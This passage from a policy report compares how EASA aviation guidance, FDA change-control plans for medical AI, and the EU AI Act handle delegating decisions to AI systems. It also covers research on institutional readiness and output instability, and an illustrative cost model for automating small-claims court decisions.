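European aviation has the most detailed plan for moving from one degree of delegation to the next. In a concept paper on machine learning, EASA sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two parts.

| EASA level | What the system does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information, or helps someone choose an action | Makes every decision and carries it out |
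| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees everything, can override it and stays accountable |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None during the operation |

EASA's level 1 corresponds to a system that advises. Level 2 covers more than one of the four degrees used here, because it includes both systems that wait for approval and systems that act unless someone overrides them. EASA considers that accountability stays as it is at levels 1 and 2, but accepts that level 3 would require rethinking who is accountable for the result.

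The levels describe how much authority an AI system has, and EASA separately grades how dangerous a failure would be. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in the most critical functions. For air traffic software, this rules out the top two of four grades. An agent that kept aircraft a safe distance apart would very probably fall into one of those two. EASA may relax this limit as it gains experience.

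EASA also proposes "learning assurance", the closest thing in its guidance to a safety case for a trained model. Developers would have to show that their data represent the conditions the model will operate in, that they found and corrected errors in the training, and that the model handles unfamiliar cases. This is a sensible replacement for tracing requirements to lines of code, but EASA admits that accepted methods don't yet exist for some of the hardest requirements.

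Most of this is still guidance or proposals. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). A second proposal would add them to the rules for each part of aviation, including air traffic management. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving towards those requirements. EASA (2026) has also consulted on its first guidance for level 3 and for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Project Bluebird has used for some of its agents. None of these rules would bind the FAA or Bluebird's partner NATS, because the United States and Britain have their own regulators.

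### Medical devices that change

Regulators approve medical software for a stated purpose, such as detecting one eye disease, but manufacturers want to keep improving it. The FDA addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* lists the plan's three parts: the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

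For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it for a new camera. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 87% of disease cases in a fixed set of images before any clinic receives it. The maker could then release the update without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A change that the plan didn't cover, such as adding another eye disease, could still require one.

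This partly solves the problem of suppliers' updates, because the regulator sees the test before the change. It works best when the manufacturer controls the model. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model can't plan for changes that the model's owner hasn't announced. The FDA's guidance also isn't legally binding, as Knobbe Martens points out. And a plan doesn't show whether the new version suits a particular hospital's patients, so hospitals would still have to rerun some past cases themselves.

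### The EU AI Act

Of these sets of rules, only the AI Act covers courts. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to take effect in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

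The high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act include emergency patient triage and helping a judge research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. A supplier can be exempt from the high-risk duties if its system only does preparatory work, but this exemption may be narrow. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidance from the European Commission treats a specific recommendation as "decisive", even if a person makes the final decision. A tool that recommends who should win a case would therefore probably not be exempt, though one that finds relevant documents could be.

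Civil aviation is mostly outside the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA's proposals are meant to do this. The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component in a product. A feature that only makes a scanner faster doesn't count unless its failure could endanger someone, for instance by giving a patient too much radiation.

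The Act's human oversight duty is better than simply requiring a signature. Suppliers must design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and can guard against automation bias. Users must assign people with the training and authority to do this. But *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) finds that institutions still make important choices about how to carry out and evaluate the review. A court could apparently meet the duty by assigning a well-trained judge, without ever measuring how many of the software's errors she catches.

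Court software will also get less outside scrutiny than many medical devices. Independent bodies assess most of the riskier devices before sale, whereas a supplier of court software can assess its own product. A court that builds a system on a model it bought may count as the supplier, and would then assess its own system.

Systems already in use get more time to comply. Modulos, which sells compliance software, reads the final text as giving public authorities until August 2030, though Mondaq calls the dates for these systems unclear. If Modulos is right, a court could buy a system in 2027 and use it for almost three years before the duties applied.

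| Service | What the rules cover | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Software for diagnosis or treatment, and emergency triage in the EU | Staff rotas, forecasts of free beds, most note-taking |
| Air traffic control | Advice and supervised action, under EASA's proposals | The most critical functions, and action without supervision |
| Courts | Help with research and decisions, in the EU | Filing and other administration, and all courts outside the EU |

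Assessments under the rules also mostly cover a product or a particular use. They don't show that a hospital has enough staff to act on a warning, or that a court could cope for a week without its software.

### Checks that public bodies lack

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) argues that institutions often aren't ready to use systems that work. It lists five things an institution needs: approvals and a workflow that suit the system, suitable data, people who can review its output and act on it, funding beyond the pilot, and a clear legal basis. The list comes from two projects in Philippine schools, one estimating children's body measurements from photographs and the other looking for early learning problems in recordings of children reading.

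The photograph project collected data and built an early model within two months. Collecting data in more schools took more than another six months because the team had to negotiate access and approval at each site, and the project has still reached only about a dozen schools. For the reading project, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and somewhere to refer flagged children.

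Legara and colleagues draw on two projects in one school system, which can't show that institutions meeting all five conditions do better. They also work for that system's AI research centre. But their point about referrals applies directly to hospitals, since screening helps little if nobody can treat the patients it flags. They treat some gaps in readiness as reasons to stop and others as reasons to stay with a small pilot, rather than reducing readiness to a score. This approach suits a staged handover.

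Yorke looked at what public bodies check about AI output. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable setups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. Accuracy, judged against human coders, varied little between setups, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different topics from different setups. Even with the same setup, about 5% of questions switched topic at least once in five runs.

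If software that sorted legal claims behaved like this, a quarter of litigants could get a different result because of a choice a technician made without much thought, and the court's accuracy figure wouldn't show it.

Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% when Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, although no answer had improved. A supplier could make its product look better in the same way by leaving disputed cases out of a test. A rule that sent low-confidence answers for human review flagged 0.9% of answers under one setup and 41% under another. Part of that gap may come from how Yorke extracted the confidence scores, but an institution that relies on such a rule should know which cases it sends for review.

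Yorke then read 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services. They covered nearly all the elements of such checks, including testing, monitoring and human review, but did not consistently tell public bodies to report how often answers change, which errors different setups share, which cases a test left out, or whether the review rule picks the right cases. Yorke looked only at written requirements, so some bodies may do these checks anyway. The experiment covered one older model and a task on which people can reasonably disagree, so the 24.3% does not indicate how a current legal or medical system would behave.

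Public bodies should also check that the research they cite concerns the kind of system they are buying. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed widely cited papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. For example, a safety case for a language model that advises on bail couldn't rely on studies of simple risk formulas.

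### What a careful handover would cost a court

The figures in this example are invented. A court decides 20,000 small claims a year, and each takes a judge 1.5 hours, or 30,000 hours in total. Suppose the law allows software to decide the claims instead. The losing party appeals in 8% of claims, and a judge spends three hours on each appeal. Judges also audit a random 5% of claims by deciding them from scratch.

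| Judge-hours a year | 8% of claims appealed | 24% of claims appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 4,800 | 14,400 |
| Audit | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 6,300 | 15,900 |
| Saving before standby and system costs | 23,700 (79%) | 14,100 (47%) |

People may well appeal more once they know no judge has read their case. If appeals triple, the saving falls by 9,600 hours but is still large. The court shouldn't discourage appeals, since the scheme depends on them.

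The court also needs standby judges in case the software fails. Suppose it wants enough judges to decide 40% of claims by hand, which takes 12,000 hours a year. At the lower appeal rate, appeals and audits occupy judges for only 6,300 hours, so the court must pay for another 5,700 and its saving drops to 18,000 hours. At the higher rate, it already employs enough judges, who could put appeals aside during a failure. Tripling appeals therefore reduces the saving by 3,900 hours rather than 9,600.

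If an hour of a judge's time costs £200 and the system costs £1.5 million a year to license, secure and test, the court saves £2.1 million a year at the lower appeal rate and £1.3 million at the higher one. The court would break even if litigants appealed 35% of claims. These figures leave out any increase in the number of claims and any value people place on having a judge.

The court can use the audit of about 83 claims a month to decide when to suspend the software, but this method detects problems slowly. If the court accepts a 5% error rate, it could suspend the software after any month in which the audit finds nine or more errors. With a true error rate of 5%, this would happen by chance about once in 44 months. If an update doubled the error rate to 10%, the court would take just over two months on average to notice, and by then the software would have decided about 185 extra claims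 wrongly. A larger audit would catch the problem sooner, but doubling its size would take another 1,500 hours a year. The court would also need to know how often two judges differ on the same claim.

A six-month shadow trial would cost about £750,000 for the system, plus the reviewers' time. It would save nothing while it ran, because judges would still decide every claim. At the lower appeal rate, the court would recover the £750,000 in a little over four months of normal operation.
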